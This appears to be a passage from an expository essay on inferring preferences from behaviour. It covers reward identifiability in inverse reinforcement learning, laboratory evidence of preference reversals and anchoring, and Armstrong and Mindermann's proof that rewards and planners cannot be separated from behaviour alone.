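The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the possible next states. So for softmax agents, unlike perfect ones, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity when the reward depends only on the state and action. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) state in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that shaping never changes the policy and that any two rewards with the same policy differ only by shaping. They take the discount factor as known, because it can't be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions or data. They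 also set σ to 1, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves the choices unchanged.

One member of the set is the counterpart of the zero reward for perfect choosers. If $V = 0$ everywhere, the reward for each action is σ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This describes somebody who likes an action more the more often he takes it, and who expects the same from every state, so has no reason to look ahead. The construction works for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability. An observer who doesn't restrict the rewards therefore can't refute the softmax model with a record from one environment, even if the person decides by some quite different process.

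Random errors are also informative when people compare sequences of events instead of acting. Skalse and colleagues consider unlimited comparisons between any two sequences, including single steps. If people err with softmax probabilities, these comparisons identify the reward for every transition that can occur, whereas error-free comparisons leave at least the scale of the rewards unknown. But the extra information comes from knowing the exact form of the errors, and they warn that many other kinds of error would not supply it.

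### Picking one reward by a normalisation

Econometricians usually choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour by imposing a normalisation, a condition that exactly one of them satisfies. The most common normalisation fixes the reward for one action in every state. For example, Rust set one action's reward to zero in his model of bus engines.

Return to the translator, with a discount factor of 0.9 and σ = 1. Suppose the translator now works on half of all mornings, whether rested or tired. One economist assumes that a day off is always worth 0. Another thinks a day off is more pleasant after a hard day, and so gives it 0 when the translator is rested and 2 when the translator is tired. The formula then gives them these rewards:

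| State and action | Day off always worth 0 | Day off worth 2 when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, work | 0 | −1.8 |
| Rested, day off | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, work | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tired, day off | 0 | 2 |

In the first column, the translator doesn't care about anything. In the second, the translator dislikes working when rested but does so half the time because it makes the next day off worth 2. Discounted by one day, that is 1.8, which offsets the dislike. Both columns imply the same choices, so we would need knowledge from outside the record to prefer one economist's account over the other's.

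Recent estimators make this step explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that earlier methods got a unique reward only by adding restrictions, often implicitly. Its method estimates the policy, then solves an equation for the one reward that meets a condition the user states. In each state, the condition can fix the reward for a chosen action or any weighted average of the rewards.

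Sometimes there is evidence for the condition. In medicine, for example, researchers might have records of how patients fared under standard care. If those outcomes measure what the doctors are trying to achieve, averaging them for each kind of patient gives the number that can't be inferred from the doctors' decisions. Without such evidence the method still returns a precise answer, but that precision is little evidence that the normalisation is true. The paper also acknowledges that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the recovered reward may not be theirs.

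Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time and choose the simplest one that fits the policy, meaning the one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain, and then begins another stretch. This is a sensible way to get a readable answer, and in many engineering problems the reward rarely changes. But if someone's tastes changed often and a steadier reward could also explain their behaviour, the algorithm would return the steadier one.

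### When the ambiguity does harm

The economists' disagreement doesn't matter for some purposes. If an agency offers the translator a bonus worth 1 for each day of work, adding it to either column gives the same forecast, that the translator will work on 73 per cent of mornings. This is because the two sets of rewards still differ only by shaping, and the bonus doesn't change the environment in which shaping cancels.

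The choice among fitting rewards also doesn't affect how policies rank in that environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, from any given starting state, the difference in value between two policies is the same under every fitting reward. A program that only has to choose the best policy in the environment where it learned the reward can therefore use any of them, even the one made from the logarithms of the observed frequencies.

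Now suppose the agency switches to short jobs, so that working when rested no longer leaves the translator tired the next morning. The first economist predicts no change, since all the rewards are zero. In the second economist's model, the translator worked when rested only to enjoy the day off afterwards, and that reason is gone. Working now gives 1.8 less reward than a day off and leads to the same state, so the second economist predicts that the translator will work on only 14 per cent of rested mornings. The two models fitted the past equally well and gave the same forecasts for the bonus.

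The economists also disagree about how well off the translator is. Waking up rested is worth the same as waking up tired in the first column, and 2 more in the second. A friend who could give the translator a good night's sleep wouldn't know whether it would make the translator better off, even with a perfect record of the translator's choices and a perfect model of how they choose.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state as well as the present state and action. Suppose a bus is late half the time, and a commuter's choices imply that taking it is worth 5 on average. Arriving on time might be worth 10 and arriving late 0, both might be worth 5, or, if the commuter enjoys missing the first meeting, arriving on time might be worth 0 and arriving late 10. The choices fit all three possibilities, so they don't determine whether taking the bus would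 be worth 10, 5 or 0 if it became perfectly reliable.

In general, a learned reward can fit one environment perfectly and still imply any average reward in a second environment for every action whose consequences have different probabilities there. An engineer who learns a reward in a simulator and uses it in the world therefore has no guarantee that it will be right, even if the simulator is only slightly wrong. Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, the commuter's kind of ambiguity disappears, but the translator's remains.

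### Watching the same tastes in different circumstances

The economists' forecasts differ for the short jobs, so the translator's choices about those jobs would also show which forecast is right. The first column fits both periods if the translator still works on half of rested mornings, and the second fits if that figure falls to 14 per cent.

Cao and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Each policy gives one formula for the reward, with its own unknown $V$, and the two formulas must agree for every action in every state. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, this requirement determines the reward up to an added constant. For the translator, either the switch to short jobs or a second discount factor would be enough. If no reward satisfies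 both formulas, the observer learns that at least one assumption was wrong.

Amin and colleagues reportedly reached a similar conclusion without the softmax rule. If the reward depends only on the state, an observer who can choose which environments to watch someone in can identify the reward up to an added constant and a change of scale. Amin, Jiang and Singh also studied a program that acts for a person in a sequence of tasks. Whenever the program does something the person considers a mistake, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of mistakes low.

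Combining two environments replaces the normalisation with an assumption that tastes are the same in both. This assumption is often easier to believe, but a translator who switches to short jobs may come to like the work more, and two people who discount the future differently may well differ in other ways. The environments must also differ substantially. If only one job in a hundred were short, the translator would behave almost as before, and small errors in the estimated probabilities would become large errors in the inferred reward. For a policy such as the Danish car tax, an economist may have no second environment.

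### Beliefs and desires

All these proofs assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. Cao and colleagues, for example, estimate the transition probabilities from what actually happens and assume the agent plans with the same ones.

The translator in the earlier example, who has a discount factor of 0.9 and correct beliefs, takes days off when tired. If the translator wrongly believed that a day off makes no difference to a tired person, the best plan given that belief would be to work every day. An observer who knows that days off are restorative, and assumes the translator knows it too, will infer that working tired is worth at least 1.9 to the translator. In fact, the translator wants to be rested but doesn't believe a day off would help. Because the translator never takes a day off, experience won't correct the belief.

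A single choice can also fit different combinations of beliefs and values. A woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a nuisance with a disutility of 1. She may think the chance of rain is 20 per cent and give a soaking a disutility of 10, so that leaving the umbrella at home has an expected disutility of 2. Or she may think the chance is 60 per cent and give a soaking a disutility of only 3, for an expected disutility of 1.8. Both figures exceed 1, so she takes the umbrella in either case.

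Decision theorists study this under the name of state-dependent utility, because it arises when the value of a prize depends on which event occurs. Suppose a person ranks bets by expected utility. The person thinks event $s$ has probability $p(s)$, and $u(s, x_s)$ is the utility of the prize $x_s$ that the bet pays in that event. For any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive for every event,

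$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right].$$

If one person has beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$, a second person with beliefs $q$ will rank every bet the same way if their utilities in each state are $u$ multiplied by $p/q$. Choices among bets therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility.

Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, and it gets unique probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same whichever event delivers it. Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage with the case of a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may prefer to bet on her survival because money would be of little use to him without her. Suppose he thinks her chances are even and values money four times as much if she lives. He will then bet like someone who values money equally either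 way and thinks she has an 80 per cent chance. His choices can show whether he prefers more money to less in both events, but not whether the extra money matters equally in both, as Savage's method requires.

Knowing what an agent wants isn't always enough to predict what it will do, because its beliefs about new situations may still be unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees an AI system's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them and the resulting utility. They assume the system is competent, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it has been observed.

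In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The system could have either of two models of the world. Both imply that the first treatment succeeds in two patients out of five and the second in three out of five, and they agree on how success rates vary with blood pressure. The observer then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment will now succeed in one patient out of five and the second in four. Under the other, the first will succeed in four out of five and the second in two. The system has only seen patients who have that blood pressure naturally. Its past decisions don't show what it expects when a drug fixes the blood pressure, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

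Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which the observer can rule out a decision. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was already common in the observed data, and in the medical example it fails for both treatments. Where it holds for a dangerous action, the observer can be sure, without knowing everything the system believes, that a competent system will avoid that action.

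## Laboratory evidence that choices depart from stable preferences

An observer of everyday behaviour usually sees each choice once and has to assume how the person's wants led to it. An experimenter can test part of that assumption by offering the same options again and changing only the frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as a default or the wording of a question, that changes what people choose without changing the options. If someone chooses x over y under one frame and y over x under another, an observer who reads preferences directly from choices will infer contradictory preferences.

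### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Suppose a safe bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

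In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time.

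Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because the students rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them. Nor do random slips. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and reports the wrong bet with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both times, $d$ the share in which the long shot wins both times, $b$ the share in which a student chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite reversal. Then

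$$a+d-b-c = (1-2r)(1-2s), \qquad ad-bc = p(1-p)(1-2r)(1-2s).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.25 for any probability $p$. In the first experiment the value is about 0.29, and the other two experiments also give impossible values. Slips of this kind would produce reversals in both directions, but the students' reversals went overwhelmingly in one direction.

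These students didn't play the bets, so they had little reason to think hard about prices. In another experiment, 14 students played for money, with a roulette wheel deciding the outcomes. Each student named a selling price for a bet, and the wheel then picked an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the student played the bet. Students gained nothing by exaggerating, because the price they named determined only whether they sold, not how much they received. The experimenter explained all this at length, took each answer three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers before the last round. Six of the 14 still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and another five reversed sometimes.

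Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. When choosing between two bets, they can compare them feature by feature, without that starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets, each containing a long shot and a safe bet, supports this. As the long shot's prize increased relative to the safe bet's, more students bid higher for the long shot than for the safe bet, but the relative size of the prize had no bearing on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected their choices but not their bids.

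Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect, at least as a problem for economics, but found it too, as they reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Collins and James (2015), the effect persisted through all their changes to the method.

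Markets weaken preference reversal. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James, reversals became less common in these experiments. One explanation is that experience teaches people what a bet is worth to them. But bidders in the study's auctions also adjusted their bids towards the market price, so some may have become more consistent by copying others.

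### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In preference reversals, the prize that raises the stated price is a real feature of the bet. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, instead used a number unrelated to the goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

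Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For every product, students with above-average numbers offered at least 57 per cent more than the rest. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, and they explain it with a student whose number ends in 25. She has only a vague idea of what wine is worth to her, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for the rare one. She could say yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she happens to say yes, then to be consistent she must value the rare bottle, and anything else she thinks better than the ordinary one, at more than $25. Her prices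 will look as if they came from settled preferences, although they depend on an arbitrary first answer.

A student might reasonably take a suggested price as a hint about quality, so the next experiments used something participants could judge for themselves. The experimenters played an unpleasant, high-pitched tone to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing tones of different lengths. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer tones.

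An auction didn't remove the effect either. Bids converged within each group of six to eight bidders, but towards a level that depended on the group's starting number. Groups that started from 10 cents earned 8 cents per tone, while those that started from a dollar earned 59 cents.

People's dislike of the noise seems to have been more stable than the price they put on it. In a version with longer tones and larger payments, 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Students with high social security numbers had demanded $5.76 on average to listen, against $3.55 for those with low numbers, but the experimenters found no effect of the number on the ranking. An observer who looked only at the prices would infer that students with high numbers disliked the noise more, which their rankings don't support.

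The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence for preference reversals. Later studies have found smaller anchoring effects than the original experiments did. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak anchoring, and none when people priced lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and also found a smaller effect. The threefold difference in keyboard prices, which comes from about eleven students in each fifth, is therefore a poor guide to how far an irrelevant number usually moves a price.

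### Craving and the value of a future dose

How much people value something can depend on their state when they choose. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a study by Giordano and colleagues (2002) of people with long experience of heroin addiction. The researchers used real money and real drugs to measure how much subjects would pay for a dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, at a set future time. Subjects who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving opioids when they answered, even though the future situation was the same for both groups.

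Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts don't fully appreciate the strength of a craving when they aren't having one. That is plausible, but the difference in price would be the same if the satiated subjects had judged correctly and craving had led the others to exaggerate. Both groups could also be wrong. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to know what the dose was worth to the subjects when they received it, and any price they offered then would also depend on how strongly they were craving it.

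### Many people choose consistently

Sippel's subjects often failed the axioms of revealed preference, but a failure can be large or trivial. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman measured the size of such failures in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). More than a thousand Dutch adults each made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that the computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with equal chances for each. The prices of the accounts changed each time, as the prices of bread and milk did for the household in the first section.

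The researchers scored each person with an index based on Afriat's work. It measures how far the person's budgets must shrink, for the purpose of comparing bundles, before the contradictions disappear. The bread and milk household spent 10 each day when the other day's bundle would have cost 8. If a bundle counts as rejected only when it costs less than 80 per cent of what the household spent, neither purchase contradicts the other, so the household scores 0.8. Someone who satisfies the generalised axiom exactly scores 1. The Dutch adults averaged about 0.88, well above the typical score for random choices, and many came close to 1. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier.

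This is evidence against the view that choices are chaotic, and it is compatible with the anchoring results. The Dutch adults made all 25 choices on the same kind of screen, so the experiment tested their consistency within one frame. The students who priced wine and noise were also orderly within one frame, and only a comparison between groups showed that their prices depended on an irrelevant number.

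Consistent choices can also be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant describe a man who always picks what will make him least happy. In the Dutch experiment, a subject who always put the whole budget in the left-hand account would satisfy the generalised axiom, but whenever the right-hand account was cheaper, he could have had the same chance of a larger payment by using that account instead. A subject who misread the odds could also satisfy the axiom while dividing the budget wrongly in every round.

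Ariely and colleagues add that people can make their choices consistent simply by remembering them. A shopper who recalls every earlier choice and accepts that preferences shouldn't go in circles will never violate transitivity, even if the early choices were accidents. They also cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that shoppers who picked affordable bundles at random would still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rose. The generalised axiom is a stricter test, which random shoppers would usually fail given enough choices, but shoppers can pass it just by remembering their earlier choices.

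### Asking people which choice was a mistake

An experimenter who has caught somebody in a contradiction can point it out and ask what the person wants to do about it. Psychologists and economists have tried this with a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
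| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, and D over C. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If those tickets make no difference, A against B is the same choice as C against D. The rule that such shared outcomes shouldn't matter is called independence, and expected utility theory depends on it. Leonard Savage, whose own theory includes a version of the rule, at first made these choices too. He then reversed one and described this as correcting an error.

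Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem tests a similar rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, apparently because they like to know the odds.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people problems like these and then showed them written arguments for and against their choices. For the Allais problem, a critic can say that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant. A defender can answer that someone who gives up a certain million and draws ticket 1 will regret it bitterly, whereas someone who picks D never had a certain million to lose. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their answers. Those who didn't change apparently disagreed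 with Savage that they had made an error, though some may not have followed the argument.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. In their main experiment, 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University students, considered six rules, including independence and transitivity. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Under transitivity, for example, a subject who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would select C over A in the same case, to see whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent.

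The subjects then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the experimenters showed subjects each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

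| Rule accepted and then broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule only | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Consistency (choose the same way each time) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

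In the remaining cases, subjects either changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice that violates a rule as a mistake if the person would not keep that choice after understanding the rule and what it implies. By that standard, the subjects treated about half the violations as mistakes. Obedience to the experimenter can't explain all of this, because subjects who had broken an opposite rule were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices. Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed few of their choices, but they had seen arguments about particular problems and had not first endorsed a general rule.

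A shorter online version with 500 people tested only independence and its opposite. When people broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, whichever of the two rules it was. Because the rates were the same, the online revisions aren't evidence that people had recognised independence as the better rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck put the result down partly to less attentive subjects.

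People who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning tended to favour the independence rule when they revised. They changed their lottery choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent, while higher scorers did each about equally often. If people revised because they now understood the problem better, one might expect the opposite pattern. Some may instead have used the rule to settle choices they found difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and that all of them had ended up consistent with it.

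A refusal to revise is also hard to interpret. Dominance is the rule that one should choose one lottery over another if it gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. It is hard to see why someone who wants more money would break this rule, and 90 per cent of subjects accepted it. Yet they left about half of their violations unrevised. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some subjects may not have understood how the rule applied, or may have been too tired to revise their choices. If people leave such clear errors uncorrected, leaving their Allais choices unchanged isn't good evidence that those choices express a preference.

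When people do revise, they can satisfy independence by changing either choice. Someone who picked A and D can switch to A and C, which is cautious, or to B and D, which is bold. An adviser who knows only that the person accepts independence doesn't know how much risk the person wants to take. The revised choices show this only if we assume that the later, better-informed choice expresses the preference. That assumption is often reasonable, but after another round of choices we would again have to decide which ones to trust. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that any data could show whether a person who took x when y was available would have been happier taking y.

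After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after the experimenter showed how she could exploit them, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't insist that these students were irrational, since a rough way of pricing bets may save effort and do little harm when nobody sets out to exploit it.

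An interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how hard it can be for people to make their choices and prices agree. A student preferred a safe bet to a long shot every time, but valued the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein walked him through a series of trades. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He agreed at once that his answers didn't fit together. But when she suggested lowering his price for the long shot to 399, he said he wouldn't be willing to part with it for that. When she asked whether he could honestly prefer to play the long shot, he said no, he would be happier with the safe bet.

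## The proof that preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by behaviour alone

An observer who followed that student for another year might learn to predict every choice and price and still not know which bet the student really wanted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after seeing any sequence of events, who only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because real observers have far less data and computing power, and he thought researchers had made very little headway on it.

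Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine what the person wants from any such table without assuming something about how wants lead to actions. Welfare economists had already proved closely related results. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to replace such an assumption.

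### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how well or badly the person pursues goals. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a procrastinator's planner returns policies that put off unpleasant tasks. *Human irrationality* (2021), which uses the same framework, calls a person irrational if the planner fails to return the best policy for at least one possible reward function.

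If the person's policy is $\pi$, then any planner $p$ and reward $R$ for which $p(R) = \pi$ form a decomposition of $\pi$, and the observer has to find the right one.

The observer knows the policy and the environment exactly. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy covers what the person would do after any series of events, including events that never occur. More watching in that environment can't help, because the observer already predicts every action correctly. An observer can identify a softmax chooser's reward by watching them in a second environment, but only if the observer knows that this is how the person chooses. If the observer doesn't know how the person chooses, the ambiguity can remain after any number of tasks.

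Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward, which is true by definition. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could not have produced that behaviour.

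Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Its planner is also absurd, since it would make a person behave the same way whether they loved or hated the results. But an observer who rejects the planner for that reason is relying on a view about people that the policy doesn't contain.

### Five accounts of one smoker

Suppose a man smokes whenever he has a craving and abstains whenever he is calm. Here are five decompositions of that policy.

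| Account | Reward when craving | Reward when calm | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Smoke 0, abstain 0 | Smoke 0, abstain 0 | Follows his policy whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | Smoke 1, abstain 0 | Smoke 0, abstain 1 | Takes the larger immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Smoke −1, abstain 0 | Smoke 0, abstain −1 | Takes the smaller immediate reward |
| Ordinary | Smoke −1, abstain 1 | Smoke −1, abstain 1 | Takes the larger reward when calm, and smokes when craving whatever the rewards |
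| Reversed | Smoke 1, abstain −1 | Smoke 1, abstain −1 | Takes the smaller reward when calm, and smokes when craving whatever the rewards |

The ordinary account is the one his friends would give. He wants to abstain, and he manages it until a craving defeats him.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three accounts of any policy, which they call degenerate. The indifferent account combines the planner from the proof with a reward of zero. The greedy account rewards the person for whatever he does, as in the earlier example of the commuter. This sounds sensible for the smoker, who could enjoy cigarettes during cravings and dislike them at other times, but applied to somebody's whole life it would reward every typing error and every forgotten appointment. The anti-greedy account reverses the sign of every reward in the greedy account and assumes that the person always takes the worst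 option.

One can reverse any account in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, $-p$, as the planner that responds to each reward as $p$ would to its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Given the reward $-R$, $-p$ therefore returns $p(R)$, the original policy. Reversing the ordinary account gives a man who wants to smoke all day, does the opposite of what he wants when calm, and gets what he wants only when a craving takes over.

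Suppose a friend can hide the cigarettes during a craving, so that the smoker has to abstain. Each time, this raises the smoker's reward by 2 on the ordinary account, lowers it by 2 on the reversed account, lowers it by 1 on the greedy account, raises it by 1 on the anti-greedy account, and leaves it unchanged on the indifferent account.

### How much a helper can lose

The friend might hope to find a cautious strategy that does fairly well on every account. Armstrong and Mindermann limit this hope with a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for programs whose reward signal may be corrupted. The bound concerns regret, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Write $V_R^{\pi}$ for the expected total reward of the helper's policy $\pi$ when the true reward function is $R$. The regret is

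$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of every total. The best policy for $-R$ is therefore the worst one for $R$, and adding the regrets for the two rewards gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the helper's policy. It is the most that anyone could lose under $R$, so the helper loses at least half that amount under at least one of $R$ and $-R$. This remains true when $R$ is the reward function that allows the largest loss. So whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

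The smoker's friend can lose up to 2 per craving. This happens if the friend hides the cigarettes and the reversed account is true, or leaves them out and the ordinary account is true. If the friend decides by tossing a coin, the average loss is 1 under either account, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) derives a similar bound for a program that has an unlimited archive about a person but can't ask for anything new. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but the person would prefer a different action in each. The program's chances of picking the right action in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper adds that this bound doesn't make learning personal preferences impossible, but more data of the same kind can't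 supply the missing information.

These are worst-case bounds for a helper who takes the reversed account as seriously as the ordinary one. A real friend would dismiss the reversed account and hide the cigarettes. The bounds show only that the friend's confidence must come from something other than the record of when the man smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an additional premise.

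### The argument about simplicity

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. To make this rule precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. In many other problems where every answer fits the data, learning becomes possible if we assume that simpler answers are more probable.

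The degenerate accounts are at most slightly more complex than the simplest decomposition of the person's policy, because a program can compute what the person does instead of listing it. Suppose the program for the simplest decomposition is $n$ bits long. We can add $c$ bits of code that apply its planner to its reward, which produces the policy, and then output a planner that always returns this policy, together with a reward of zero. The result is the indifferent account, and its complexity is at most $n + c$. No decomposition has complexity below $n$, so the indifferent account is within $c$ bits of the minimum. The same method produces the greedy and anti-greedy accounts, and in each case the added code does not depend on how complicated the person is.

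Adding two minus signs to a program for a planner and a reward gives the reversed account, and adding two more gives back the original. The complexities of the two accounts therefore differ by at most a few bits.

The number of bits these steps take depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 means the ordinary account of the smoker and every other account takes a million characters. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the steps described above never add more than a small number of bits, $c$. With that definition, their results on the degenerate and reversed accounts can be proved almost immediately. It is a judgement that familiar languages are reasonable in this sense, but it is easy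 to accept, since finding the action with the largest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison.

### The part that remains a conjecture

A simplicity rule can still favour the ordinary account when the degenerate ones are within a few bits of the minimum complexity. Under the usual version, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so an explanation 10 bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable. If the ordinary account were the simplest, and the degenerate ones were each 20 bits longer, the rule would strongly favour the ordinary account. Armstrong and Mindermann need the ordinary account to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones to show that simplicity favours the latter. They state this only as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

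They argue first that an account of a person's biases contains a lot of information. An account of anchoring in Ariely and colleagues' experiments would have to specify how far an irrelevant number moved each student's price for each product, and so what the student would have offered without it. The degenerate accounts contain no such information. On the indifferent and greedy accounts, nobody ever makes a mistake, and on the anti-greedy account, everyone makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

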